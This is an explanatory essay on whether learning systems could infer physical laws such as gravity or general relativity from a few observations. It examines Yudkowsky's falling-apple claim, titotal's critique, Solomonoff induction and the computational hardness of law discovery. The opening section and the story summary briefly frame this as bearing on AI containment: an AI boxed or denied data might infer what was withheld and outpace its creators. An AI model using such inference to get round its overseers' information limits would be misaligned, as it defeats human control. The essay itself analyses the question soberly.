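# How Much Physical Law Machine Learning Can Recover from Few Observations

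## The falling-apple claim and what counts as recovering a law

A physical law is a compact rule, usually an equation, that holds across many situations. For example, a single formula for gravity covers apples, moons and comets. People discovered the known physical laws through centuries of observation and experiment. Machine-learning systems, programs that adjust themselves to fit data, can now do part of that work, but people have long disagreed about how many observations it requires.

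Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, took an extreme position in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with commentary in the middle. He wrote that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a webcam would invent general relativity as a hypothesis by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple. He added that it might need only one frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass at rest. A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind far more capable than any human one, and a Bayesian one gives every hypothesis a probability and revises those probabilities as data arrive. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass curves space and time.

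The question matters for AI safety because several safeguards limit the information an AI system has. Developers can cut a system off from the outside world, train it in simulation, or leave dangerous subjects out of its training data. These safeguards are less effective if the system can infer the missing facts from a small amount of data.

### A message at one bit per second

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to change, one each second. Each becomes either brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256, so each change carries one bit.

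The people of this Earth look for repetition first. They cut the message into groups of 32 bits and find that the first group differs from the second in only 7 places, and from the 513th in only 6. Two random 32-bit strings would differ in about 16. Groups resemble both the next group and the one 512 places later, which suggests a grid 512 cells wide. The stars stop after a month and a half, having sent 256 rows, or 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits.

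An ordinary flat picture does not fit the grid, because cells change less along a row than down a column. After years of work, two models remain. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. In the other, it is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells update by a fixed rule. Ten years later a second picture starts to arrive, and its first 128 bits rule out the automaton, because the new picture looks nothing like a next state of the old one. Small motions in the five-dimensional space account for it well. The third picture, after another ten years, supplies second derivatives, and the physicists have to make major revisions to their equations. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

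The number three has a simple reason behind it, and the apple shows it. One frame gives a position, x₁. Two frames give a velocity, (x₂ − x₁)/Δt, where Δt is the time between frames. An acceleration takes three:

a ≈ (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁)/Δt²

Newton's second law relates force to acceleration, and calculating acceleration from positions takes three frames, so no one could compute the force on a moving apple before the third frame. At 30 frames a second, an apple released at the first frame has fallen 5.4 millimetres by the second and 21.8 by the third. These positions give an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared.

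The story is weak evidence, since its author decided how well the physicists would do. Readers who commented under *That Alien Message* also pointed out that these physicists bring thousands of years of science and a lifetime in a world of solid objects to the pictures. Yudkowsky partly answers this in the text. He argues that mathematicians would have invented vector spaces, projections and calculus even in a world that gave them no physical use for them, much as Riemann worked out curved geometry before Einstein needed it. That seems right for the mathematics, but it is less clear that a mind with no experience of solid objects would expect to find objects, forces and motion behind a grid of numbers, and the plot depends on that expectation at every step. The objection also matters for the story's moral, because the humans stand in for an AI and the slow, trusting aliens for the people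 who built it.

### What the claim asserts

Yudkowsky's claim is more careful than its reputation suggests. He writes that after three frames the superintelligence would have general relativity under direct consideration, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newtonian mechanics, and he does not write that it would believe the theory. He also offers to bet, though not at very extreme odds, that no mind will ever come close to using its sensory data efficiently. He supports the claim about general relativity partly with the remark about Riemann and partly with a counting argument about how many hypotheses each bit of data can rule out.

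Critics usually attack a stronger version of the claim. One early commenter took the argument to imply that general relativity should be the most probable theory after three frames. In 2023 titotal, a computational physicist and blogger, described the strong reading as two claims. The first is that a superintelligence that saw only three frames of an apple would give a high probability to Newton's law of gravity. The second is that after one frame of an apple and one of a blade of grass, it would give a decently high likelihood to general relativity. titotal rejects both, chiefly because the frames lack the measurements that would single out either theory. titotal concedes that there is a milder reading, in which the machine only invents the equations while playing with mathematics, but replies that this would not be a deduction, since a monkey at a typewriter could write down the equations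 too.

The monkey objection is fair against the mildest reading of the claim. A program that printed every formula in order of length would eventually reach Einstein's equations without seeing an apple. "Under direct consideration" has to mean more than that, presumably that the machine gives the hypothesis enough probability to affect what it does next. The passage leaves open how much probability that is. On this reading, most of the criticism of the confident version doesn't apply, but the claim depends more on what the machine thought plausible beforehand than on what it observed of the apple.

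### Four levels of recovery

Whether three frames are enough also depends on what "recovering a law" means, and people use the phrase for quite different achievements. Planetary motion is a good example because astronomers reached these achievements at different times. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same history to examine whether AI models that predict well have understood anything.

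The least demanding achievement is to **predict the next observation**, such as a planet's next position given its past ones. This requires no equation. A planet that retraces its path returns to the same places at regular intervals, so an astronomer with a table of its positions over one full period can look up where it will be.

The next level is to **find an equation in given variables**. Johannes Kepler, working in the early seventeenth century, found that a planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. If r is the planet's distance from the Sun and θ its angle from the point of closest approach, then

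r = a(1 − e²)/(1 + e cos θ)

where a sets the size of the ellipse and e how stretched it is. Two numbers now give the shape of the whole path. The gain in accuracy was enormous: according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008), the planetary models he inherited typically erred by several degrees, and the system he left was nearly 100 times more accurate. Yet the ellipse gives no reason why planets should follow it, and as Vafa and colleagues note, Kepler's geometry could not be carried over to problems other than predicting trajectories.

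A harder task is to **find the variables** as well as the law. Astronomers' tables don't list force, so Isaac Newton had to construct that quantity before he could state a law about it. In the simplest case, a planet on a circular orbit of radius r and period T accelerates toward the Sun at 4π²r/T². Kepler had found that T² is proportional to r³ across the planets, so the acceleration is proportional to 1/r². Newton noticed this connection during the plague years of 1665 to 1667, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaac Newton*. The finished law gives the force between two bodies as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant of nature.

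The hardest achievement is to **find an explanation that holds in new situations**. Newton applied his law of gravity to comets and showed that some travel on ellipses and must return at regular intervals, while others follow hyperbolas and never return. According to EBSCO's *Principia by Isaac Newton*, he had less success with the Moon and the moons of Saturn because he lacked data. Even with a correct law, good predictions about a new system require measurements of that system.

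Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) call prediction "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of the world. They conjecture that a learner can predict cases far outside its experience only if it grasps the mechanism. Newton's comets are a good example of such cases.

The same four levels apply to the apple. Guessing the fourth frame is prediction. Writing the distance fallen as ½gt², with g a constant, is finding an equation in given variables. Tracing g to the mass and size of the Earth, which the camera does not show, means finding new variables. A theory of gravity that also covers the planets is an explanation that holds in new situations, and general relativity belongs at this last level. Yudkowsky's superintelligence would start with a set of complete theories and check which of them fit the frames,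 rather than work up through the levels one at a time.

### Priors, inductive bias and sparse data

A hypothesis, in this setting, is a candidate rule definite enough to make some observations more likely than others. A learner's prior is how plausible it holds each hypothesis before it sees the data. Bayes' rule combines the two. For Einstein's theory E, Newton's theory N and data D:

P(E|D)/P(N|D) = [P(D|E)/P(D|N)] × [P(E)/P(N)]

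The left side is the odds between the two theories after seeing the data, and the last factor is the odds before. The middle factor is how much more likely the data are under one theory than the other. For a falling apple, it is almost exactly 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton’s Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* explains that Newtonian gravity is a limiting case of general relativity, just as uniform gravity is a limiting case of Newton's inverse-square law. Near the ground, the predictions of all three differ by far less than a webcam can resolve. A reasoner that considered Newton's theory a thousand times more plausible than Einstein's before the first frame will therefore still do so after the third. The falling-apple claim depends on the prior, at least for choosing between those two theories.

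Most machine-learning systems have no explicit prior, but every learner has an inductive bias, meaning that it tends to choose certain kinds of rules when many fit the data. Vafa and colleagues appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which states, roughly, that if any rule at all might have produced the data, no learning method beats another on average. A method that does well with little data does so because its inductive bias happens to suit the process that produced the data.

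An inductive bias can come from a design choice that looks unrelated to physics. Liu and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on simulated planetary orbits. They kept the physics the same and varied how many past positions the network could use. With a hundred positions, the network's internal values most closely tracked the dimensions of the ellipse, as in Kepler's description of orbits, but with only two they tracked the gravitational force, as in Newton's. Two positions are enough in principle because, by the same arithmetic that gave the apple's acceleration, the present position, the previous one and the force together determine the next position over a short time step.

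Noise is the part of a measurement that comes from the measuring process or passing disturbances rather than from the law. Suppose each webcam frame has an independent error of about a millimetre in the apple's position. These errors produce a typical error of about 2.4 millimetres in x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁, whose true value is 10.9 millimetres, so the estimate of gravity is typically off by more than a fifth.

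A learner that treats noise as law overfits, meaning it matches the data it has seen but fails on new data. Overfitting is easy with three frames, because some parabola passes exactly through any three heights at different times, however the object moved. A perfect fit to three frames of one apple is therefore no evidence of constant acceleration, and the fourth frame is the first that can test it. A frame with many moving objects is more informative, because a single law has to fit all of them. Liu and colleagues saw overfitting in a simpler experiment with sine waves. Networks trained on only 10,000 data points got better at predicting unseen waves for a while, then got worse as training went on.

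The usual protection is to hold some data back. The physicists in *That Alien Message* show bright students only the first 32 rows of a picture and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. Everyone regards the complicated models fitted to the whole picture as "probably worthless".

Observations can be sparse in three ways, which people often treat as one. There can be few of them, such as three frames, and collecting more solves the problem.

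Observations can be **noisy**. Kepler inherited the records of Tycho Brahe, the best naked-eye observer of the age. According to *Lecture Notes* on Kepler from Hobart and William Smith Colleges, the best model with circular orbits around the Sun missed Brahe's position for Mars by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. If Brahe's errors had been much larger than this, Kepler would have had no reason to give up circular orbits. Better instruments reduce noise, and so does averaging many measurements, provided that the errors are not all in the same direction.

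The observations can also be **incomplete**, covering only some of the relevant quantities or conditions. titotal stresses that the Earth, which pulls the apple down, never appears on the webcam. Planetary records have a similar gap. Every planet orbits the same Sun, so a thousand years of planetary positions would not show how the pull depends on the mass of the central body. An astronomer would have to look at something else to learn that, such as the moons of Jupiter.

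## How few observations could suffice in principle

The best argument for the falling-apple claim comes from counting bits. Yudkowsky accepts the common objection that a finite amount of data can reveal only so much about the world, but argues in *That Alien Message* that this limit is far above anything human scientists have achieved. Whether he is right depends on how much evidence it takes to identify a law and how much of what a camera records helps identify one.

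### What one bit can do

Suppose that every hypothesis under consideration predicts the next bit outright. Those that predict a 0 hold a share p of the learner's probability, and those that predict a 1 hold the remaining 1 − p. The learner expects a 0 with probability p, and a 0 would eliminate the share 1 − p. It expects a 1 with probability 1 − p, and a 1 would eliminate the share p. On average, the next bit will therefore remove

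p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The expected share of probability that a bit removes is largest when p, the learner's probability of seeing a 0, is one half, and then it equals one half. A single bit can remove more. If p is 0.01 and a 0 arrives, it removes 99% of the probability, but the learner expects a 0 only one time in a hundred, and the average removed at that p is just 2%.

Twenty bits of evidence can pick one item out of 2²⁰, or about a million, if each bit rules out half of the remaining candidates. A law's description length is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed language. There are 2ᴷ strings of K bits, so about K bits of evidence can be enough to single out a law of length K. For K = 1,000, there are about 10³⁰¹ candidates, and about 1,000 bits can be enough to single out one of them, which is as much data as 125 characters of plain text.

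The figure is the same for a learner that favours simple laws. Suppose the learner assigns a law of length K a prior probability of 2⁻ᴷ. Each bit that rules out half of the remaining probability doubles the probability of every surviving hypothesis, so K such bits raise the correct law's probability from 2⁻ᴷ to 1.

### The length of physics and the bits in a picture

*A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) treats a physical theory as a program and measures its complexity by the program's file size. It considers the Standard Model (the theory of the known elementary particles and every force except gravity) with gravity added. A complete description takes about three pages of first-order logic, a formal language for mathematics. At 3,000 characters a page and 8 bits a character, that is about 72,000 bits. People who have argued about the apple online guess that general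 relativity alone would take a few thousand bits of Python.

A single colour frame of 640 × 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains 7,372,800 bits, about a hundred times the larger estimate. The number of bits therefore doesn't rule out identifying all of known physics from one frame.

However, both sides of the comparison are biased in the camera's favor. The estimated length of the laws of physics depends on what the language used to write them already contains. A Python program that calls a differential geometry library is short because the library's length isn't counted. *Seeking Inspiration from the Standard Model in Order to Go Beyond it* counts the bits in the Standard Model's structure and parameters but leaves out the general physics and the concepts a newcomer would need first, arguing that including them would take a huge number of bits and hide the theory's simplicity.

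The frame's 7 million bits are also mostly redundant or unrelated to gravity. Neighbouring pixels in a patch of sky are nearly the same, so the patch carries no more information than a much shorter compressed version. Random flicker in the sensor resists compression but has nothing to do with gravity. Yudkowsky himself says that a bit tells a learner nothing about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across the worlds the learner thinks possible. The apple's height, to the nearest of 480 rows of pixels, carries at most log₂ 480, or 8.9 bits. Three frames supply three heights, and so at most 27 bits. Shadows, reflections and the bend of a stalk may add more, but it is hard to say how much.

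Describing the scene also uses many of the frame's bits. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* requires a complete theory to specify where the observer is and what the observer can perceive, as well as the laws. *Algorithmic complexity*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, compares the laws of physics to a program that prints every possible book, which is much shorter than one that prints only *Romeo and Juliet*. The laws may likewise be short, while the information needed to locate the Earth is enormous.

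This makes it harder to argue that a learner would reach deep physics quickly. The shortest hypothesis that accounts for the frames may contain little physics. The rule "A red disc speeds up steadily as it moves down the grid" includes no planet, lens or curved space. A fuller theory ranks higher only if it saves more bits in describing the data than it takes to state the extra theory. Suppose general relativity takes 5,000 more bits to state than the rule about the disc. It would have to save more than 5,000 bits in describing the frames, but for a slow apple on a webcam the two predict almost the same thing.

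The fuller theory would have a better chance with a long and varied recording. A single account of light, matter and gravity could shorten the descriptions of ripples, shadows and falling fruit, and the bits needed to state it would be spread over all of them. The bit-counting argument is much more convincing for such a recording than for three frames of one apple.

### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff published an exact version of this preference for short descriptions in 1964. Solomonoff induction treats all data as a string of bits and considers every program that could have produced it. The programs run on a universal machine, which is a computer that can imitate any other. A program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2⁻ˡ, so each extra bit of length halves it. The weight of a string s is

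M(s) = Σ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᵖ⁾

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with s, and l(p) is the length of p. (The sum leaves out programs that merely add unread bits to a shorter one.) Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes M(s) as the probability that the machine's output starts with s when its input comes from fair coin flips. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(s1)/(M(s0) + M(s1)). As data arrive, programs that printed something else drop out, and the survivors keep their relative weights.

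Suppose the data come from a program of K bits. That program is never eliminated, so the total weight, which starts at no more than 1, can never fall below 2⁻ᴷ. Each time the predictor chooses the likelier bit and is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight disappears. This can happen at most K times, even if the sequence goes on for ever. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the same limit on the number of wrong predictions, namely the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence (the length of the shortest program that prints it).

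Measurements usually involve chance, and then even a perfect predictor gets some bits wrong. The sensible test is how close the learner's probabilities come to the true ones. Let mₜ be the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to a 1 at position t, and let μₜ be the true probability. Solomonoff's bound is

Σ E[(mₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (K ln 2)/2

where the sum runs over all positions, E is the average over the sequences the source might produce, and K is now the length of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities. A fixed constant, which depends on the machine, belongs on the right-hand side as well.

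Hutter's proof starts from the fact that the learner's weight for any string is at least 2⁻ᴷ times the string's true probability, up to a constant. The total relative entropy over the whole sequence is therefore at most K ln 2, where relative entropy measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The squared error at each position is at most half the relative entropy there, so adding up the positions gives the bound.

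For K = 1,000 the limit is 1,000 × 0.693/2, or about 347. Each probability that is wrong by 0.5 counts 0.25 towards this limit, so even in an endless stream a learner could, on average, be that wrong at no more than 1,386 bits. It could be wrong by 0.1 or more at no more than about 34,700 bits, which is less than half of one per cent of the bits in a single webcam frame.

### What the bound leaves open

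The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. If a short rule and a longer, correct one agree for the first million bits, the learner will favour the short rule throughout. It will make mistakes once the two disagree, and the total will still be within the bound. A learner given only observations of falling apples could therefore keep favouring something like Newton's theory, and make its errors years later when its data first included starlight bending around the Sun.

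K also has to cover the whole source of the data, including the parts irrelevant to what is being learned. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the example of a program that learns to tell black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but a realistic account of which films exist would be very complex, and K includes both. For a webcam in an orchard, K includes the trees and the weather. A value of 1,000 might suit a law of motion alone, but not the webcam images from which a learner would have to infer it.

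Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that the learner can still learn a simple rule in complicated data, though their guarantee is much weaker. They consider a rule that sorts inputs into two classes, written as a program of k bits that runs within a fixed time limit. The squared errors on the answers then add up to at most a constant times k³(log k)⁴. For k = 1,000, k³ alone is a billion, compared with 347 for the earlier bound, but the actual total could be far lower. The unsquared errors can add up without limit, though perhaps very slowly.

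*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that a weighted mixture of hypotheses can predict well without identifying the true one. Two programs that always print the same bits keep the same relative weights forever, even if one describes curved space and the other describes forces. Solomonoff's bound concerns the first of the four levels of recovery, predicting the next observation, so someone who wanted a law would still have to extract it from the mixture.

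### How the choice of language decides short contests

These program lengths depend on the programming language, and with little data the choice of language can determine the prediction. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates this with a string of zeros. In an ordinary language, the program for "zeros forever" is shorter than the program for "ten zeros, then ones". But the second program can be shorter in a language that has "ten zeros, then ones" as a basic command.

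Suppose the two programs take 10 and 16 bits in the first language, and 16 and 10 bits in the second. After ten zeros, both programs fit the data perfectly. If they are the only candidates, their weights differ by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. A learner using the first language assigns a probability of 64/65, about 98%, to another zero. A learner applying the same method to the same data in the second language assigns that probability to a one.

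In this example, the eleventh bit settles the matter. More generally, a program written in one language can run in another if a translator is placed in front of it, so description lengths in the two languages differ by at most the translator's length. If the translator is c bits long, the weights differ by a factor of at most 2ᶜ, and enough evidence will overcome the difference. Neth accepts that learners with different languages almost surely converge in the long run, but notes that this gives no reason to trust either of them after a finite number of observations.

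A compiler, the program that translates between two languages, can easily be longer than a law of physics. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) acknowledges that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical compiler. If the compiler is 10,000 bits long, two learners may need about 10,000 relevant bits to agree, and the apple's three heights supply at most 27. The problem would go away if one language were the natural choice, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes the choice of machine, which determines the language, as a long-standing open question.

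*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* proposes putting all existing scientific knowledge in front of the new data. The combined string is long, so its continuation depends much less on the language. Young (2026) reaches a similar position from machine learning in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*. His method spreads its weight over many universal machines and shifts that weight as it goes through a training dataset. Its average excess error, compared with the true source of the dataset, falls to zero as the dataset grows. Both remedies are reasonable, but they change what the falling-apple claim would mean, because a learner that needs only three new frames after learning from a large body of earlier data has not learned physics from those three frames alone.

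### Enough information and too little computation

The argument so far has assumed a learner with unlimited computing power, which Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine when he describes the theoretical limit. No machine can carry out Solomonoff induction, however fast it is, because no program can find the length of the shortest description in every case.

The proof resembles an old paradox about "the smallest number that requires more than twelve words to specify". Suppose a program could calculate the length of the shortest program that prints any given number. A programmer could then use it to search through the numbers in order and print the first whose shortest program is longer than a million bits. The search program would be much shorter than a million bits, yet it would print that number, which is a contradiction. *Uncomputability and physical law* (2013) concludes that the most concise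 description of a set of physical laws is also uncomputable in general. Physicists can find a shorter theory than the one they have, but no general procedure can confirm that a theory is the shortest.

A real system could approximate the ideal, for example by ending the search for shorter programs after a fixed time. Neth uses an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that every computable approximation fails on some lawful sequence. For any predictor that a computer can run, a simple program can generate a sequence by computing, at each step, which bit the predictor rates as more likely and then writing down the other one. The predictor never does better than guessing on this sequence. Two approximations can fail on different sequences, so Neth concludes that their predictions may continue to disagree however much data both receive.

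The more practical difficulty is time. A computer that tested 10¹⁸ programs a second would need about 10²⁸³ seconds to try every 1,000-bit string, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Scientists instead use partial successes to guide their search, and a superintelligence would presumably do this much better. Complexity theorists study how much computation problems require, including whether some clever method always finds the answer quickly.

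Here "quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a quick method, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. If they are right, even a superintelligence could not solve NP-hard problems quickly.

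Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, prove that one version of symbolic regression, the search for a formula of any form that fits a set of data, belongs to this group. Their proof starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether some given whole numbers can add up to a target, with repeats allowed. They turn the numbers into the input variables of one observation, turn the target into its output, and allow only addition in the formula. With inputs of 6, 9 and 20 and an output of 44, the formula x₁ + x₂ + x₂ + x₃ fits exactly. With an output of 43, no formula does. Such problems are easy with three numbers, but no known method solves all the large ones quickly.

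This proof uses a single observation, so the difficulty lies entirely in the search. The difficulty remains when the formula may also contain arbitrary constants, a case for which Virgolin and Pissis add a second observation. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion in *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*, using a different hard problem about connecting points in a network. However, Virgolin and Pissis define success as the best possible fit to the given data, and they neither reward short formulas nor test them on new cases. Physicists want a short formula that predicts, and will often accept one that fits slightly less well.

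Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf (2010), in *Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard*, study laws of change, and they give the learner far better data than any webcam could. Their systems have a finite number of states and are subject to outside influences and noise. In the classical case, a list p holds the probability of each state, and the law is

dp/dt = Lp

where L is a table of the rates at which the system jumps between states. A snapshot is a second table, E, which gives the probability of every later state from every starting state. After one unit of time, E = eᴸ. The experimenter knows E and wants L.

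Working backwards means taking the logarithm of a table, and a table can have infinitely many logarithms. Similarly, a filmed wheel that makes a quarter turn between frames looks exactly like one that makes a turn and a quarter. Each oscillating part of the system adds an unknown whole number of extra turns, and most combinations give an impossible law, such as one with negative jump rates. Fifty such parts with only two options each give about 10¹⁵ combinations.

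Cubitt and colleagues prove that no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP. They start with a hard logic puzzle whose statements come in groups of three, with exactly one true in each group. They build a snapshot in which zero extra turns stands for "false" and one extra turn for "true", so that a valid law exists only if the puzzle has a solution. The problem stays hard even with more snapshots at other times. The accuracy required grows only as a power of the system's size, so the difficulty doesn't come from needing extreme precision. The result holds for both classical and quantum systems.

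These worst-case results show that no method is quick on every problem of a given kind, but they don't establish whether the problems found in nature are among the difficult ones. Delivery companies plan good routes every day even though finding the shortest route is NP-hard in general. Virgolin and Pissis note that most programs for symbolic regression use rules of thumb, which give up the guarantee of the best answer to run in a practical amount of time. Cubitt and colleagues also derive a useful method from their proof. It searches through the combinations, always finds a correct law if one exists, and is practical for systems with few moving parts.

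Newton and Einstein found their laws without a general method for solving hard logic puzzles, so at least some of the searches that matter are feasible. Cubitt and colleagues remark that the dynamics physicists encounter are typically much easier to analyse than their theorem suggests. They leave open why this is so, and whether some physical principle rules out the intractable cases.

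## What a set of observations leaves undetermined

Even a learner with unlimited computing power is limited by its data. If two laws predict the same observations, no analysis of those observations can show which one is true. A law is identifiable if the data rule out every other candidate. titotal argues, against the falling-apple claim, that a few frames fall far short of identifying the law of gravity. Mathematicians have studied the same problem for differential equations and proved when even a perfect recording fits more than one law.

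### titotal's critique

titotal begins by conceding a good deal. The first image rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly before the second image, points near its centre shift more than points near its edge, and markings vanish on one side while new ones appear on the other. A learner could infer a solid object in three dimensions. The third frame shows that motion can speed up.

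After that, the argument goes, returns diminish quickly because the frames are so alike. titotal asks what frame 21 could add to the first 20. For an object falling with constant acceleration, frame 21 reduces the error in the measured acceleration by about 12%. But it adds almost no information about the cause of the acceleration, which a theory of gravity has to explain.

Many causes would produce the same frames. The camera could be on a spaceship accelerating upwards, or the ground could exert a constant force on everything above it. Objects could have a hidden property, like electric charge, that draws them to the ground. They might also speed up naturally unless something stops them. Newton's explanation requires the unseen Earth, a body about 25 orders of magnitude more massive than anything in view, with a centre 6 or 7 orders of magnitude further away. titotal thinks Ockham's razor,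 the preference for simpler explanations, counts heavily against Newton's.

Even a learner that guessed there was a planet could not work out its size. The acceleration at the surface is g = GM/R², where M is the planet's mass and R its radius, so a planet with a quarter of the mass and half the radius would give the same g. The bent blade of grass is similarly ambiguous, because how far it droops depends on the ratio of its weight to its stiffness. Grass twice as stiff would bend identically under twice the gravity.

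Henry Cavendish got around this kind of problem in the eighteenth century by isolating the variable he wanted, the pull between balls of known mass at a known distance. According to titotal, this took a 160-kilogram ball, a torsion balance (a rod on a wire that twists under very small forces) and a cage to keep out wind and vibration, conditions that someone filming fruit would not create by accident.

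Some of the figures in the critique are wrong. For two apples of mass m a distance r apart, the force is Gm²/r² and the acceleration of each is Gm/r². With m = 0.1 kg and r = 0.5 m, the force is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² N and the acceleration is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s².

| Quantity | titotal's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Force between the apples | 2 × 10⁻¹² N | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² N |
| Acceleration of each apple | 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² |
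| Distance each moves in 10 seconds | 0.1 nanometres | 1.3 nanometres |
| Time until they collide | 5 days | about 30 hours |
| Mercury's anomalous precession, per century | 38 arcseconds | 43 arcseconds |

The main mistake was using the force as the acceleration without dividing by the mass. Mercury's anomalous precession is the slow turning of its orbit that Einstein's theory explains but Newton's does not.

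The conclusion still holds by a wide margin after these corrections. A movement of 1.3 nanometres is less than a millionth of a pixel if each pixel covers 2 millimetres. titotal estimates the force of a gentle breeze on an apple at 0.02 newtons, about 7 billion times the gravitational pull of the other apple.

titotal's argument is weaker where it says that two apples falling side by side without approaching each other are evidence against Newtonian gravity, for a learner that knows nothing of the Earth. Newton's theory, with the real value of G, also predicts no visible approach. During a one-metre drop, the pull would have to be roughly 700 million times stronger to move each apple by one pixel. The video therefore rules out a very strong attraction between apples but is consistent with the real one.

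### Three frames in pixels

Suppose the webcam records the fall at 30 frames a second and each pixel covers 2 millimetres. As before, the acceleration can be calculated from x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁, which is 10.9 millimetres, or about 5.5 pixels.

Suppose also that the only error comes from rounding each position to the nearest pixel, which has a standard deviation of 1/√12, or 0.29 pixels. The middle position counts twice, so the errors combine to 0.29 × √(1 + 4 + 1), or about 0.7 pixels. The three frames therefore give g to within about 13%, or 9.8 ± 1.3 metres per second squared. This assumes that the learner knows the size of a pixel and the length of a second. Otherwise, it can only give g as 5.5 pixels per frame squared.

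The effects that would distinguish the deeper theories are far smaller. If gravity follows an inverse-square law, then over a drop of height h = 1 m it changes by a fraction

2h/R = 2/(6.37 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁷

General relativity's corrections to Newton's theory at the Earth's surface are of the order of

gR/c² ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰

where c is the speed of light.

Averaging N independent measurements reduces a random error by a factor of √N. To reduce the 13% error to the size of the inverse-square effect, the learner would need (0.13/(3.1 × 10⁻⁷))², or about 1.7 × 10¹¹, sets of three frames, which is about 540 years of uninterrupted falling. The relativistic effect would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ sets, or 110 million years. This many sets would only make the error equal to the effect, and making it five times smaller would take 25 times as many sets.

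Following each apple through the whole metre is much more efficient. The fall lasts about 14 frames, and fitting a curve to all of them gives g to within about 0.2%. Reducing the error to the size of the inverse-square effect would then take about 40 million drops, and reducing it to the size of the relativistic effect would take about 8 trillion. Forty million drops is a large but not unreasonable amount of data for a machine.

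Averaging removes only errors that vary independently from one drop to the next. If every apple starts from the same place, the rounding errors repeat exactly, and a million drops are no better than one. An apple that falls a millimetre nearer to a camera a metre away appears to accelerate 0.1% faster, so if the learner misjudges the camera's distance by a millimetre, every measurement is off by about 0.1%. Air resistance reaches about 2% of the apple's weight by the end of the drop, roughly 70,000 times the inverse-square effect. The learner could include the air in its model, but it would need to know the drag to better than one part in 70,000. Removing the air would be easier, which is titotal's point about isolating variables.

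The calculation also shows that the video barely constrains the form of the law. titotal asks why the force should vary with distance as 1/r² rather than as 1/r³ or not at all. Even a force that varied as 1/r¹⁰⁰⁰ would weaken by only 0.016% over the metre, well below the 0.2% error from a single drop.

### Three replies

Some readers of the critique replied that it focuses on the wrong part of the image. The apple's fall yields only a few numbers, while light, shadow and background fill the rest of the frame. Shading shows the apple's shape and the direction of the Sun. Water drops bend light, and the lens may bend red and blue light by different amounts. These readers suggested that a superintelligence might use such clues to derive James Clerk Maxwell's equations for light, and then use those equations to derive relativity.

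A learner could get a good deal of geometry and some optics from a single image, but the route to relativity is much less convincing because it depends on the speed of light. Light crosses a one-metre scene in about 3 nanoseconds, and the gap between frames is 10 million times longer, so its travel looks instantaneous in three frames. A webcam also reduces the spectrum at each pixel to three totals, for red, green and blue, and infinitely many spectra give the same three. titotal adds that even a full spectrum would be hard to interpret for a learner that didn't know what temperature was.

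The background could be more useful if it included the night sky. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple is, and its acceleration towards the Earth is about 1/3600 of the apple's. Comparing the two would test the inverse-square law over a 3600-fold change in acceleration, instead of the change of three parts in ten million over the apple's fall. The learner would still have to work out the Moon's distance, and three frames would be far too few, but a month of varied observations could test the law in a way that centuries of watching apples could not. General relativity would remain out of reach for the webcam, because the Sun's gravity shifts starlight that grazes it by 1.75 arcseconds, which is about a two-hundredth of a pixel when 640 pixels span a 60-degree view.

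Another reply is that a learner can consider a hypothesis without confirming it. A person might weigh three or four theories at once, while a superintelligence could weigh millions, so general relativity might be among them at a low probability. The pixel calculation doesn't rule this out. But many other theories would fit the observations equally well, including the 1/r¹⁰⁰⁰ force. Considering general relativity is useful mainly to a learner that can choose what to observe next, since it could test the theory by looking at Mercury or at stars during an eclipse. A learner restricted to the webcam can't make those observations.

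One reply is that simplicity may favour the deeper theory. Einstein's field equations fit on one line for someone who already knows the mathematics of curved spaces. They are hard to solve, but this kind of prior depends on how simple a theory is to state, not how long it takes to compute. Different objects fall at the same rate, which is another clue. titotal offers the accelerating spaceship as a rival to gravity, but Einstein built general relativity on the principle that no experiment in a small enough laboratory can distinguish gravity from acceleration.

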